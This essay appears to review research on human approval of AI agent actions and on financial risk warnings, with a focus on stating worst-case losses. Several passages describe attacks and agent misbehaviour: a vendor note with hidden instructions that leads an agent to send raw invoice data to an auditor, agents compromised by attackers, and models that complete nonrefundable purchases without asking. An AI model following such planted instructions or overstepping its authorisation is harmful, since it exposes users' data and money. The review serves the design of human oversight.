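Under either explanation, a dollar figure is less likely to cause panic than the prospect of an electric shock or cancer. But how people react to a $20 penalty is a poor guide to how they would feel about losing a month's rent. The prompt also doesn't show a probability, so people can't combine one with the figure. They may not look for one either. Sunstein cites a study in which people making hypothetical business decisions rarely asked about probabilities.

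The emotional explanation has also lost some of its support. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, but when the chance of getting it was 1 percent, 70 percent did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction: 51 percent chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely. They didn't repeat the shock experiment, so its result may still hold.

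Tversky and Kahneman note that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether, which makes their responses hard to predict. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025, and 90 percent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. An owner who thinks fraud never happens could read "$2,000" and still approve the action.

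People may also care more about how often they lose than how much. *What Drives Risk Perception?* (Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 other people saw nine graphs of possible yearly returns, all with the same average of 6 percent. Participants rated how risky each investment looked and how likely they would be to invest. The chance of losing money explained 84.8 percent of the variation in average risk ratings among professionals and 78.7 percent among everyone else. It did better than every other combined measure the researchers tried, including the maximum loss and a version of prospect theory that used Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

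If the shop owner thinks the same way, a 30 percent chance of losing $50 will look riskier than a 1 percent chance of losing $2,400, even though its expected loss is lower ($15 versus $24). Selling a put option can be deceptive in the same way, because it brings frequent small gains and a rare large loss. A worst-case figure would show people a risk they tend to underrate, but they might not give the figure much weight. However, the participants had to find the maximum loss at the edge of a graph, whereas a prompt could print it in large type. They also had no money at stake, and the percentages describe nine average ratings, not how well anyone could predict one person's choice.

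Prospect theory predicts that people are less cautious when they are already losing. Given a choice between a certain loss of $3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing $4,000, most people take the gamble, even though its expected loss is $3,200. A replication of the original study, with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, found the same tendencies on 16 of its 17 questions, according to IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020). A trader whose agent proposes to hold a losing position might approve despite seeing a larger worst-case loss, because refusing means accepting a loss now.

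### Anchoring and the conflict between predictions

Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number seen beforehand, could make approval more or less likely. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. A worst case of $2,000 could likewise raise the owner's estimate of what a typical failure costs and make them refuse. But if the previous prompt showed $28,800, $2,000 may look small. A low figure that covers only part of the risk could also reassure people who would otherwise have been careful.

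The other predictions differ in what they imply for the two approval rates:

| If the person… | Legitimate approval rate | Unsafe approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| can judge the odds and uses the break-even rule | about the same | falls |
| counts losses about double | falls somewhat | falls |
| focuses on the loss and ignores its probability | falls sharply | falls sharply |
| treats small chances as zero | about the same | about the same for rare failures |
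| judges risk mainly by the chance of losing | about the same | about the same |
| hopes to avoid a certain loss | about the same | about the same |

More than one row could apply to the same person on different days. None of the studies behind the table involved an agent or an approval prompt, so they can't establish which row matters most when someone is looking at a phone and wants to get back to work.

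### How often to ask

Besides the user's decision to approve, a loss figure could inform the designer's choice of when to interrupt the user. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for agents that carry out long tasks.

The research began with observations of eight people supervising real agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually read through the record from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps. An early mistake can waste the whole run if users check only at the end, but if they check after every step, they spend most of their time confirming work that was fine.

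The model uses the probability that the agent gets each step right, and three times: how long the user takes to confirm a result, how long they take to inspect a step when looking for a mistake, and how long the agent takes to redo a step. If the user last checked at step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish is the sum of

- the time to confirm step j
- the chance that every step since i was right × the expected time to finish from j
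- for each step m where the first mistake could be, the chance that it is there × (the time to find, correct and redo it + the expected time to finish from the step before m).

An algorithm starts from the final step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point.

For the shopping task in their user study, Zhou and colleagues assumed eight steps, each with an 87.5 percent chance of success, which gives a 34 percent chance of getting all eight right. If the agent makes a mistake on step one and the user checks only at the end, redoing all eight steps at 20 seconds each takes 160 seconds. A check after step four would reduce that to 80 seconds.

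In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, mostly with one planted mistake per task. Compared with checking only at the end, checking at the points the model chose cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 percent. It saved about 29 percent when the mistake came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. No group checked at other intervals, such as after every third step, so the results are stronger evidence for checking partway through than for the model's exact timing.

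Participants wanted more checks on tasks they considered important, such as planning a trip, and fewer on tasks that seemed easy. Yet the agents often failed at shopping, which many people thought was trivial. Prompts triggered only by a large worst-case loss would similarly miss some failures, because an agent could make many small mistakes that add up to a large loss without any one of them reaching the threshold.

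The model accounts only for time, and nobody in the study could lose money. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding financial loss in future work, along with mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. For payments, the user would also have to check earlier, before the money leaves, because an agent can redo an image edit but may not be able to get a payment back.

Suppose the shop owner can phone the supplier first, which takes $5 worth of time and always reveals whether the deal would fail. Calling is better than approving blindly when p × L is more than $5. For the regular supplier, p × L is $2, so the owner should approve without calling. For the unknown website, it is $200, and calling first turns an average loss of $164 into an average gain of 0.9 × $40 − $5 = $31, because the owner can still take the deal when it is sound. A large loss figure may therefore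 do more good if it prompts a check than if it prompts a refusal.

Real checks are less reliable than that phone call. In the eight-person study, participants missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials, although two of those involved hotel bookings where what counted as a mistake was debatable. The model also omits habituation, the fading of attention to a message that people see repeatedly, so it may overstate the value of each additional check.

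## Experiments on people approving agent actions

As of 6 December 2026, no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of stating a worst-case loss in money in an agent's approval prompt. Such an experiment would show two groups the same requests, give only one group the figure, and compare how many harmful and harmless requests each group approved. The closest studies tested other things, such as a sentence describing an action's consequences, rules that people wrote in advance, or a clearer record of the agent's work. Several were small, and those involving purchases didn't risk participants' own money.

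### Stating the consequence in words

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval prompt, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for requests that look fine but would break a user's earlier instruction. For example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor and the agent is allowed to send email. Just above the buttons, the prompt shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not that sending it would break the user's instruction.

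The bottle order with the twelve-month clause has a similar problem, because each payment looks normal by itself.

To test the ledger, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. Six were harmful and six harmless. The interfaces were

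- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- the same prompt with the exact details of the call, such as the file and recipient
- a log, which added the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order
- the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but quoted the instruction first, linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
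| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. The last step, from the log to the ledger, comes closest to testing the effect of stating the consequence, because both showed the same facts. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of requests, and differences among people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95 percent interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit,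 no benefit or a small harm. The adjusted estimate for legitimate approvals was a fall of 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excluded zero.

The ledger also changed the layout and let people open the supporting evidence, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the sentence caused it.

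The result also may not apply to money because the user in these scenarios had already stated a restriction, so a participant who understood the consequence could work out the right answer. A shop owner who reads "You could lose $2,400" has nothing to check it against unless they have a limit in mind, and they would still need some idea of the odds. But a loss figure might add information as well as organise it. The owner may learn of an unknown commitment from the $28,800 figure if the prompt doesn't list all the terms of the twelve-month order, whereas if it does, the figure only saves them a multiplication. I expect a loss figure to matter more when it adds information, because the two steps that did so each cut unsafe approvals by about 11 points.

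Half of the requests in the study were harmful, far more than a shop owner is likely to face. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people approved them at the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 3 more harmful actions, block about 58 more harmless ones and add nearly five hours of reading. Even ignoring the reading time, the change is worthwhile only if approving a harmful request costs at least 19 times as much as refusing a harmless one. An order that could lose $2,400 to save $40 meets that condition, but most small purchases probably don't.

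When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved as many harmful requests with the ledger as with the log (7 of 30 in each case).

The consequence statements in the user study were all correct, but a real product would need software to produce them. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no verdict on six. When the monitor could also block actions, the number of runs with a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The cases differed from those in the user study, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, if software can reliably recognise a forbidden action, blocking it seems safer than describing it to a person who might approve it anyway. Nobody has tested whether people notice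 when a consequence statement is wrong, which matters just as much when the statement is a dollar figure.

### How large a clear test would have to be

The comparison between the log and the ledger was inconclusive mainly because it was small. A standard calculation gives the number of harmful requests each group would need for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 32.5 to 24.2 percent:

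1. The difference to detect is 0.325 − 0.2417 = 0.0833.
2. A yes-or-no decision with approval probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). Adding the variances for the two groups gives 0.325 × 0.675 + 0.2417 × 0.7583 = 0.403.
3. With n harmful requests per group, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference, is √(0.403 / n).
4. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total.
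5. Setting 0.0833 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives 2.80² × 0.403 / 0.0833², or about 455.

Hossain and colleagues had 120 harmful requests per group, so the standard error is 5.8 points and they had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

If every decision were independent, 455 harmful requests at six per person would take 76 people per interface instead of 20. But some people approve nearly everything and others are suspicious of nearly everything, so six decisions from one person carry less information than six decisions from six people. The usual correction multiplies the number of requests by 1 + (6 − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. If r is 0.1, each interface needs about 683 harmful requests, or 114 people. If r is 0.3, it needs about 1,140 requests, or 190 people.

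Adding a single dollar figure is a smaller change than redesigning the prompt, so its effect could easily be smaller. Detecting a fall half as large, from 32.5 to 28.3 percent, would take about 1,900 harmful requests per group before the correction. The study would also need enough harmless requests to show that the figure doesn't make people reject more of them. If the true approval rate for harmless requests stayed at 87.5 percent, ruling out a five-point drop would take about 690 of them per group, also before the correction.

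### Purchases the user didn't ask for

Some evidence comes from prompts that showed a dollar amount. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, including a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, including $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

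One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The table gives approvals among people who saw a prompt for the action.

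| Unrequested action | Person decides everything | Model decides when to ask | Person writes rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

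Many people approved a purchase they hadn't requested even though the screen showed its price. But everyone saw the price, so the study can't show how many would have approved without it. Some participants may also have wanted the insurance once the agent suggested it, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake. The worst-case loss was also small, at $12 of imaginary money.

The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided everything and 54 percent in the group with the model. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group that decided everything was 20.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The gap with the model's group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had assigned later recruits only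 to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without them.

Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 35 people who wrote them, 31 chose "ask" for spending money. When prompted, 19 of those 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass, though not necessarily the same 19. The table's last column leaves out people who chose "never", which could make its approval rates look too high. But even if the other four would have refused the lounge pass, 19 approvals out of 35 is 54 percent, well above the 32 percent in the first group. The groups are small, and the study can't explain the difference. It suggests that with a rule such as "ask me if I could lose more than $500", the outcome would still depend mostly on how people respond to the prompt. Earlier intentions didn't protect participants much either. They approved in 24 of the 56 cases where they were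 prompted about something they had previously said the agent should never do.

### When people want the agent to ask

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a study of shopping agents, came closer to varying the worst-case loss itself, although it never stated one. Fifteen people read profiles of shoppers and hotel guests and played those roles. For each product or room, they chose whether the agent should buy it automatically, ask first, or not buy it. The study changed one condition at a time while keeping the product and the request the same.

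In the clothing cases, one of those conditions was whether the shopper could return the item within 30 days for about $8 in postage or not at all. Removing the return option raises the worst-case loss from about $8 to the full price, while the price on the screen stays the same. When every condition was favourable, people let the agent buy without asking in 26 of 63 judgements, required it to ask in 33 and refused the purchase in 4. When the sale was final, nearly everyone wanted the agent to ask. Two people judging the same final-sale case agreed 71 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent when only the price differed from the favourable case.

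People may therefore care about what they could get back, at least when a short description mentions it. The study can't show whether they would refuse more often when an agent asked for approval, or whether "you could lose $80" would work better than "final sale". The participants came from the researchers' professional and academic network, and two of the 15 had co-written the paper and supplied 30 percent of the judgements. The main conclusions held without those two.

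Shimizu and colleagues also gave the cases to sixteen AI models. Told to buy the best match without checking back, the models went ahead with 83 percent of final-sale clothing purchases and 90 percent of nonrefundable hotel bookings. An agent that decides for itself when to ask would therefore skip many of the prompts these people wanted. Software could instead calculate the worst-case loss from the return policy and use it to trigger the prompts.

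### Permissions that cover later actions

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that narrows what "always allow" covers. For example, the user can always allow an agent to search one folder instead of all files. If the agent tries to search outside that folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Before the study, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. A narrower permission limits the damage from this habit without requiring anyone to read more. For the shop, the equivalent might be "always allow orders from this supplier, up to $500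 at risk per month". But the researchers didn't report how many harmful requests people approved, and none of the options stated an amount of money. It's also unknown whether people would choose a sensible amount.

In three further tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The other three were too vague for the software to interpret, such as an instruction not to touch the user's photos. A limit in dollars would avoid that problem if the software could calculate the loss.

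A larger study, on permission to share data, had a less encouraging result. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to make 20 decisions each about what an agent could share with other software. Five of the 20 included data that the task didn't need. Every decision came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data, and the researchers asked participants about privacy at the start to make them more cautious.

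All participants saw a general warning, but they still shared unneeded data about 78 percent of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and 38 percent of the time when they recognised it wasn't. This is some support for using a specific warning, such as "this supplier takes no returns, so you could lose $2,400", rather than a general one, such as "purchases carry risk". The support is weak because people who spotted the unneeded data may have been more careful anyway, and without a group that saw no warning, the study can't show what effect the general warning had.

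People were more guarded about finance, choosing "always share" for 22.2 percent of financial data requests, the lowest rate of the eight areas, compared with 55.6 percent for entertainment. But the risk there was mostly to privacy, and people who are cautious about revealing a bank account number may not be as cautious about approving a bottle order.

### Faster checks and false confidence

A loss figure could make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of ways to display an agent's record of its work. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave an agent three set tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task ended with an incorrect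 answer, even though participants could inspect every step.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the evidence. Another 12 employees used both this display and the original one to judge the correctness of finished answers, half of which were wrong.

Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9 percent with the old display to 77.1 percent with the new one. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. But the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted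 rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The study had so few participants that the size of that rise is very uncertain, and its 95 percent interval only just excluded zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's reasoning treated it as met. A worst-case loss calculated by the agent could also create unwarranted confidence. If the agent overlooks the twelve-month clause, the message "you could lose $2,400" may make the owner more confident in an order that could cost $28,800. However, the participants were judging finished answers, and a person about to approve a payment might be more careful.

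Confidence was also a poor sign of good oversight in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agents' work, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. An experiment on loss figures therefore has to measure which requests people approve, rather than rely on asking them whether the figure helped.

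The hardest case is an agent that an attacker has turned against its user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 303 people worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks such as screening job applicants and managing email. Only 8.6 percent noticed that something was wrong. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt the person's work and make the claim easy to check. On the shop owner's phone, that might mean a pause before the approve button works and a link from the $2,400 to the supplier's return terms.

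## Experiments on warnings that an investor could lose everything

Most of the experiments with agents were too small to detect a modest change in what people approve. Researchers have run much larger trials of warnings that an investor could lose all their money. The largest, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the United Kingdom's financial regulator, had about 950 people in each group. These trials are some of the best substitutes for the missing experiment with agents, because participants saw a worst-case loss stated in words ("You could lose all your money") before making a financial choice.

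These experiments are still only indirect evidence about approving an AI agent's actions, because no agent proposed the investments and participants in the FCA's trials made imaginary choices. The warnings also gave no amount, so a person who reads "all your money" has to work out whether that means £20 or £20,000, whereas the owner of the kitchenware shop would see $2,400.

### The 2022 trial of new warnings

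Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Going beyond ‘capital at risk’*, showed 14,250 people two mock advertisements. One was always for ordinary shares and had the usual small-print warning, "Your capital is at risk". The other was for a riskier product. For 6,618 people it was crowdfunding, in which many small investors buy stakes in a start-up, and for 7,632 it was cryptocurrency. Each person saw one of these warnings on the riskier product, chosen at random:

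- "Your capital is at risk" in small print, with "Limited consumer protection" added for cryptocurrency
- the same words in larger type on a red background
- a new text, also large and on red: "This is a high-risk investment. You could lose all your money", followed by a statement that the investor was "unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong" and a link labelled "Take 2min to learn more"
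- the new text after the sentence "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all your money"
- the new text after "Invest smart and diversify with lower-risk investments"
- the new text after a sentence that began "It's ok to be scared" and told readers they had no control over their money
- the new text after "This investment is not as popular as you think", with the percentage of UK adults who held it
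- for cryptocurrency only, the new text after a sentence explaining that the FCA usually doesn't regulate crypto investments.

That made seven groups for crowdfunding and eight for cryptocurrency. Participants answered six questions about the riskier product and rated its risk out of 10. They then advised a hypothetical friend who had saved £16,000 towards a £20,000 house deposit, planned to buy in the next couple of years, and wanted to invest to increase the savings. They could recommend putting any part of the £16,000 into shares or the riskier product and leaving the rest in a savings account. Delias and colleagues treated this advice as a stand-in for what people would do with their own money.

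One group saw the old wording in the new style, so the trial can separate the effect of larger type on a red background from the effect of the new wording.

| | Small print | Change from larger type on red | Further change from the new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdfunding: questions answered correctly | 60% | +4.3 points | +5.1 points |
| Crowdfunding: rated 8 or more for risk | 55% | +8.3 points | +18.5 points |
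| Crowdfunding: recommended to the friend | about 79% | −1.3 points* | −12.7 points |
| Crowdfunding: average amount recommended | £1,792 | +£1* | −£463 |
| Cryptocurrency: questions answered correctly | 68% | +0.8 points* | +7.0 points |
| Cryptocurrency: rated 8 or more for risk | 71% | +3.7 points* | +10.9 points |
| Cryptocurrency: recommended to the friend | about 73% | −1.8 points* | −5.5 points |
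| Cryptocurrency: average amount recommended | £1,608 | −£126* | −£313 |

*Too small to distinguish from chance.

The style alone made crowdfunding seem somewhat riskier, but people recommended it about as often as before. For cryptocurrency, the style alone had no clear effect on anything, though the new text did change people's advice. Delias and colleagues suggest that people already thought cryptocurrency was risky, so making a vague warning more visible gave them little reason to change their minds.

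Adding opening sentences to the new text made little difference. Compared with the small print, the new text alone reduced the share of people recommending crowdfunding by 14.0 percentage points, and the versions with an opening reduced it by 12.8 to 15.8 points. The version that opened with being prepared to lose everything, which repeats the worst case and appeals to loss aversion, reduced the average amount by £584, compared with £462 for the new text alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

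One of the six questions asked whether an investor could lose nothing, some of the money, all of it, or more than all of it. With the small print, 73 percent answered correctly for crowdfunding and 65 percent for cryptocurrency. With the plain new text, about 89 and 87 percent did. Most people already knew the worst case, so the warning could inform only the remaining quarter or third. The shop owner would learn more from a figure that revealed the twelve-month clause.

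The trial didn't test the worst-case statement alone. The new text also described the investment as high-risk, mentioned the lack of protection and linked to a page of further information, which about 48 percent of people opened. For crowdfunding, that page explained that most start-ups fail and that investors often lose everything, so its readers got a rough idea of the probability as well as the worst case. Among people who saw the plain new text but didn't open the page, the share recommending crowdfunding was only 4.7 points lower than in the small-print group. People who open such links are probably more careful to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the page caused most of the effect, but it is a reason to doubt that "you could lose all your money" would have had the full effect by itself.

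The average amounts include people who recommended nothing, so they fell mostly because fewer people recommended the product at all. Among those who still recommended crowdfunding after seeing the plain new text, the average works out at roughly £2,050, compared with £2,270 in the small-print group. Even with the most effective warnings, over 60 percent of participants told the friend to put some of the house deposit into the high-risk product.

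### Why ordinary shares seemed safer

The stronger warning on the crowdfunding advertisement also made shares seem less risky. When the advertisements for crowdfunding and shares both had the small print, 59 percent of people rated shares 6 or more out of 10 for risk. When the crowdfunding advertisement had the stronger warning, about 46 percent did, although the advertisement for shares was the same. The cryptocurrency trial found a smaller fall, of 6 to 12 percentage points depending on the wording.

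This affected where people put the friend's money. With the plain new text, the average recommendation for crowdfunding fell by £462, but the average for shares rose by £830. The friend would have had £368 more invested in total and less in savings. For cryptocurrency, the equivalent increase in total investment was £310. Shares are usually safer than a stake in one start-up, but they can still fall sharply within a couple of years, so it isn't clear that the friend got better advice.

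People who saw the stronger warning were also more likely to say afterwards that only the riskier product had a warning, apparently because they had missed the small print on the shares page. Missing warnings was common even without this contrast: about a third of people in the small-print groups noticed no warning on either product. Larger type on red reduced this, but up to 17 percent still missed both warnings.

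This resembles anchoring, and showing a large loss on one approval prompt could likewise make the next order seem safe. But an earlier FCA experiment found no such spillover, and Delias and colleagues think showing only two products may have exaggerated the contrast.

### The same warning on good and bad products

That earlier experiment was part of *Choosing wisely* (Feddersen, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2020), a study prompted by the failure of companies that sold mini-bonds. Mini-bonds are loans to a company that promise a high fixed return, often 8 percent a year or more, and are hard to sell early. When one issuer, London Capital and Finance, collapsed in 2019, the FCA estimated the harm at £237.2 million for 11,625 investors.

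Feddersen and colleagues asked 1,627 people to choose between pairs of advertisements for cash savings, shares, mini-bonds, cryptocurrency and other products. In the first part of the study, some people saw variations on "Capital at risk" on every product except cash savings. Others saw "You could lose all of your money invested in this product" and a comparison with a savings account. The second warning improved people's understanding of the risks, but it also led some to wrongly think they could lose more than they had invested in shares or cryptocurrency.

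Its effect on choices was less encouraging. After accounting for the advertised return, people shown the new warning were less likely to choose shares and cryptocurrency, but not significantly less likely to choose mini-bonds, the product the FCA was most worried about. They also became more likely to choose products with higher advertised returns. Feddersen and colleagues see this as a sensible demand for more reward in exchange for more risk. I am less sure, because companies used high advertised returns to sell mini-bonds. In the second part, where only one of the two products had the new warning, it made people more sceptical of very high returns.

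A warning can also stop people from looking further. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *Blackbird’s alarm call or nightingale’s lullaby?*, ran ten experiments on warnings in tweets advertising financial products and on the web pages they linked to. In the last two experiments, participants had to find a product for someone with specific needs. Only one product was suitable, because of a feature mentioned in its risk warning. Warnings in the tweets made people 7 to 14 percent less likely to choose it.

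This is probably because people clicked on fewer of the tweets with warnings and so never read the details that would have helped them choose. Mullett and colleagues also suggest that similar warnings may make all products look alike. In their other experiments, simpler warnings improved understanding when they appeared on the product page, but not when they appeared in the tweet. If the shop's agent sent a phone notification reading "You could lose $2,400", the owner might similarly dismiss it without opening the order and seeing that the supplier accepts returns.

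### Ticking a box or typing the amount

A prompt could also require the person to do something with the worst-case loss. Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, tested this kind of friction, meaning an added step that makes a person pause. In their experiment, 4,008 people imagined putting £200 into a start-up through a mock crowdfunding site. One group saw an ordinary page, and another saw a summary of the risks as short questions and answers, with icons and a prominent link to more detail. The remaining groups saw the summary and one of these additions:

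- two checkboxes to confirm that they could lose all the money and had no protection
- two boxes where they typed the amount they were prepared to lose and confirmed that they had no protection
- the same two boxes, followed by a personalised pop-up warning with a button for more information and another to continue.

The typed amount is the closest thing in the FCA's trials to a worst-case figure in an approval prompt. The table gives changes compared with the ordinary page.

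| | Questions answered correctly | Rated 8 or more for risk | Recommended to a friend | Average amount recommended | Opened the extra information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | +8.3 points | +17.1 points | −5.1 points | −£294 | +33.2 points |
| Summary and checkboxes | +10.3 points | +11.1 points | −3.8 points | −£315 | +24.8 points |
| Summary and typing | +11.3 points | +16.0 points | −6.4 points | −£458 | +32.3 points |
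| Summary, typing and pop-up | +14.1 points | +18.1 points | −8.9 points | −£597 | +46.6 points |

Every version worked better than the ordinary page, where the average recommendation was £2,245 and only 12 percent of people opened the extra information. Adding checkboxes or typing to the summary did not significantly change comprehension or what people recommended. The pop-up improved comprehension further, which Farghly and colleagues attribute almost entirely to its prominent button, because it led more people to open the extra information.

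The trial does not rule out an effect from typing the amount. Going by the published standard errors, typing could have lowered the average recommendation by as much as about £390 or raised it by as much as £60, compared with the summary alone. But typing a number in an experiment may not involve much thought. The page rejected incorrect entries, so people were probably copying the imaginary £200 they had just agreed to invest rather than deciding what they could afford to lose.

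Farghly and colleagues offer other reasons for the weak result. Interruptions may change what people do without improving what they know, and people making an imaginary purchase may have no train of thought to interrupt. People may also tick checkboxes out of habit. The group with checkboxes was less likely to open the extra information than the group with only the summary, which suggests that some people went straight to the boxes. Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, add that the summary may already have produced most of the effect.

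Dropouts complicate the result further. People in the typing group were 6.2 percentage points less likely to finish the experiment than those who saw the ordinary page. On a real site, someone who gives up at that point doesn't invest, so typing may have stopped some investments that the trial didn't count. However, 10 percent of the group had trouble getting the page to accept their entries, and some of them may have left because the form annoyed them. A similar form could lead a shop owner to abandon a good order for the same reason.

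Requiring more effort from people worked better in a third FCA experiment, which Hayes and colleagues describe in the same article. Before buying some high-risk products in the UK, people have to certify that they are wealthy or experienced enough. A separate survey suggested that about 16 percent of people qualified, but among 8,094 participants, over half of those who saw the standard form certified themselves. Fewer did so when they had to tick which criteria they met, and fewer still when they had to type supporting evidence, although the share stayed well above 16 percent. Simpler text, a time delay and an extra screen about the risks had no additional effect.

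The difference may be that this form required people to give facts about themselves. Someone without the required income had to invent evidence or stop, whereas anyone can truthfully type "£200". This suggests that asking the shop owner to enter the supplier's return deadline might affect the decision more than asking them to retype the worst-case loss. Nobody has tested that, and some of the people who dropped out at the evidence step may have been eligible.

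### Warnings that put people off sound investments

FCA staff ran the 2022 trials to inform the regulator's proposed rules for high-risk products. Investment firms have since funded research on warnings that discourage people from investments that would suit them. These firms earn more when people invest more, but their studies include evidence on real customers, which the FCA's 2022 trials lack.

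TISA's *How Do Risk Warnings Impact Investment Choice?* (2024) reports an experiment by the economists Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca. TISA is a trade body for savings and investment firms. Its members paid the participants, and Fidelity, Hargreaves Lansdown and Lloyds Banking Group sponsored the work. The economists registered their plans in advance and asked 2,754 people how they would divide an imaginary £10,000 between cash, shares and funds for at least seven years.

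One group saw a standard warning that investments can fall and "you might not get back what you put in". Another saw the same warning followed by the statement that over five years or more, shares and funds "usually give you higher returns compared to cash savings". The added sentence raised the average amount invested by about £500, or 10 percent. A chart of past returns added about £200, bringing the total increase to 14 percent.

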